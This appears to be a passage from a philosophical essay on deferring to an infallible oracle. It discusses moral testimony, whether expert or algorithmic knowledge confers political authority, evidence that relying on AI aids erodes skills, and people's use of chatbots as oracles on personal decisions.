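An oracle without values of its own can answer the question about animals. It can also answer the question about the parents if the user states exactly how much weight she gives each value. Only an oracle that knows moral truths can answer the question about pain. The most troubling kind of deference therefore arises only if the thought experiment assumes that the oracle knows moral truths, which it doesn't need to assume.

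The best-known objection to moral deference comes from Hills, who first set it out in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). It accepts that a person can learn moral truths from somebody else's word, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding why an action is right consists of abilities such as the six above.
2. People develop these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, and usually can't acquire them just by being told something.
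3. An action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
4. Someone who acts only on another person's word doesn't grasp those reasons.
5. So she does the right thing, but her action lacks moral worth.

Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he did not choose the action for the reasons that make it right. He also may not know what to do when a customer overpays by mistake, because nobody has told him about that case.

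Defenders of moral deference reply that it is an ordinary part of life. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They stand to gain from a "yes", so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Few people would find this disturbing, but they would be disturbed by a man on the shore of a lake who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa argues that the second case is disturbing because the man doesn't already know the answer, and that since he doesn't, he is right to ask.

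She also argues that moral advice can improve people's judgement, just as a junior doctor gets better at reading X-rays by consulting a supervisor. Advice probably teaches less when it is only a "yes" or "no", but people can still learn by comparing their own verdicts with the correct ones.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose a health minister who judges four out of five hard cases correctly must decide whether to close a hospital. If she ignores a source that is always right and relies on her own judgement, she accepts a one-in-five chance of wronging the patients. Her character would benefit, but the patients would bear the risk. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that ignoring the source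 would not necessarily make her understand the case any better.

Hills partly agrees. She regards moral understanding as an ideal, but thinks people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She compares them to drinkers who lack self-control. A temperate person can stop after one glass of wine, but someone who would finish the bottle might do better not to start.

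Howell doubts that the problem with deference is a lack of understanding. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic premises from the app and reasons from them perfectly. Something is still wrong with Urkel, despite how much he understands. Howell also imagines Ursula, who can't explain her actions or follow a sophisticated argument about them, but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. He finds her admirable. He concludes that the fault lies in the person's character, not in the act of deferring. For example, a man who learns from the app that he should give to the needy may give generously but feel only the loss of his money.

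Philosophers have not settled what, if anything, is wrong with moral deference. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the main explanations, including those based on understanding and virtue, but still thinks a moderate version of the objection succeeds. Philosophers agree more about what to do in a particular case. Howell thinks people should perhaps almost always defer if they can't otherwise learn a moral fact without substantial burden. Whether the minister decides correctly matters much more to the hospital's patients than whether the decision has moral worth.

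The loss is more serious over a career if the oracle answers only factual questions. The minister then needs her own judgement to decide which harms to ask about and how much they matter. That judgement could decline without her noticing, because every answer she received would still be correct.

### Why being right does not make someone the boss

The minister also has to justify the closure to people who had no part in it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), David Estlund argues that knowing what should be done does not by itself give anyone the right to enforce it ("You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"). A doctor knows more than her patient, for example, but generally needs the patient's consent to operate. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so a government that claims authority because of its knowledge needs some further argument.

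He argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, leaving out the crazy and the vicious. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this to giving economists more votes. A reasonable citizen might suspect that education brings some bias nobody has yet identified. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

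Estlund thinks accuracy is relevant. Tossing a coin to choose between two laws would be perfectly fair, but few people would feel bound by the result. A jury's verdict can bind a jailer even when it is wrong, partly because everyone can see that trials tend to reach the truth.

This gives the oracle's defenders a strong reply, because a perfect record on a thousand questions chosen by members of the public would be a reason that any citizen could inspect. A citizen who suspected a hidden bias could test for it with more questions. Economists have no such record. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, also argues that Estlund's objection does not block every argument for rule by the better informed.

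Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), would not accept the record as sufficient. By "algocracy" he means government organised around computer algorithms that limit how people can take part. He illustrates the idea with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is space. This is efficient, but the workers can't find anything without the software. He fears that public decisions will go the same way:

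1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for participation and understanding.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher considers a program that selects taxpayers for investigation. Even if citizens know that it picks the people most likely to have evaded tax, he thinks that respecting them as equals requires letting them examine and dispute the factors it uses. He does not recommend scrapping such programs, since they may catch more evaders than officials could and may be less biased. He thinks legitimacy depends on both good results and fair procedures, and he expects trade-offs between them.

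On this view the yes-or-no oracle is worse than any tax program, because its answers come with no factors. But a tax office can often use the oracle to find the missing reasons. Suppose it asks whether a firm has underpaid by more than 100,000 euros and the answer is "yes". It can then ask for a description, at most 200 characters long, of where to find documents that prove it. The firm can dispute those documents in court. Because getting the description takes only a few hours, a state should use the oracle to find evidence and punish people only on the evidence.

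Documents cannot settle some questions, such as "If we release this prisoner, will he commit a violent crime within a year?" A judge who trusts the oracle's track record has excellent reason to believe a "yes". But the prisoner has no way to contest that answer, and he hasn't yet done what the judge would be detaining him for. The oracle's track record does not help decide whether a state may lock people up for what they would otherwise do, which is a question about values.

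The oracle couldn't easily build up a public record on values either. Howell notes that checking a moral adviser's past answers seems to require already knowing the moral truth. He thinks people could sometimes test an adviser on questions they can judge and then trust it on harder ones. That might work for one person, but citizens who disagree about abortion would mark the same answers differently. A public record therefore gives everyone good reason to believe that the labour market reform will lower unemployment, but it gives nobody a reason to accept the head of government's view that lower unemployment justifies the reform's drawbacks. If the oracle is secret, citizens have no record to check, and she is asking them to take her word for both the prediction and the value judgment.

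### Losing the ability to do without it

People who rely on a good aid may also get worse at doing the task without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

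Two randomised experiments studied people who were still learning. In one, from 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the correct code. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the programmers who'd had the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The assistant saved only about two minutes, which could have been chance. Those who asked it for explanations tended to do better in the quiz than those who let it write everything.

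In the other experiment, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The ordinary chatbot often made mistakes, so this experiment is weaker evidence about accurate aids than the one with programmers.

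Losing a skill can still be worth it. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients have an adenoma and the oracle would identify all of them. Doctors who never use it find 28. Doctors who have come to depend on it find 22 on days when it is unavailable. If it is unavailable for a share u of the time, they find on average

> 40 × (1 − u) + 22 × u = 40 − 18u

This is more than 28 as long as u is below two thirds, so the patients gain even if the oracle is out of order every other day. The result would be different for an airline whose pilots rarely flew without the oracle but could lose hundreds of passengers when they did. The airline could reduce this risk by making its pilots practise in a simulator, and doctors could keep in practice by writing down their own diagnosis before they hear the oracle's answer.

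The skill of asking questions may be harder to protect. The first engineers to use an oracle would know what to ask about a bridge because they had spent years designing bridges without one. Later engineers, trained with the oracle, might know only the questions their teachers used to ask. Nobody has tested this, but the result with the programmers suggests that it matters what people ask for. A training course could require students to find the reason for every answer they receive, even if their employers will need only the answer.

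### What the questioner learns from asking

Some people already treat large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as oracles on personal matters. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) counts asking a model to make a decision or write a message as oracle use, unlike asking it to lay out the options or edit a message. The study found that this use became more common between 2023 and 2026 in two public collections containing 68,000 messages to chatbots. It also analysed 140,000 messages donated by 52 volunteers, who tended to underestimate how often they used models this way, and many were unhappy when they found out. The study did not measure whether the habit weakens people's judgement, although Cheng and colleagues consider that a risk.

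A review of earlier research suggests that people benefited from older oracles, such as Delphi, tarot cards and tossed coins, mainly by putting their question into words and noticing how they felt about the answer. In studies of coin tosses, for example, people's feelings about the result reflected what they had wanted beforehand. The result of a coin toss is unrelated to the question, so any benefit has to come from the person who tosses it. An answer from an oracle that is always right is valuable in itself and may be worth billions, but its holder can also benefit from the process of asking if she words the question herself.

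Suppose a woman considering a job in another city asks, "If I take this job, will I earn more in five years and describe myself as happier than if I stay?" The oracle answers "yes", and she is disappointed. Her disappointment suggests that she cared about more than income and happiness. Perhaps she wanted to stay near her sister. She would notice this more easily after a bare "yes" than after a chatbot's long, confident case for moving, which might talk her out of her disappointment before she had thought about it.

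A cabinet could learn something similar by drafting its question about the labour market reform. The finance minister might insist on a limit to the deficit, and the labour minister on protection for the poorest tenth of households, and they would discover that they had been supporting the same bill for different reasons. A head of government who had handed over most of her decisions might let a clerk write the question. The cabinet would then get a correct answer without having this argument. The ministers should draft the question themselves, and each should write down the answer they hope for before they ask.
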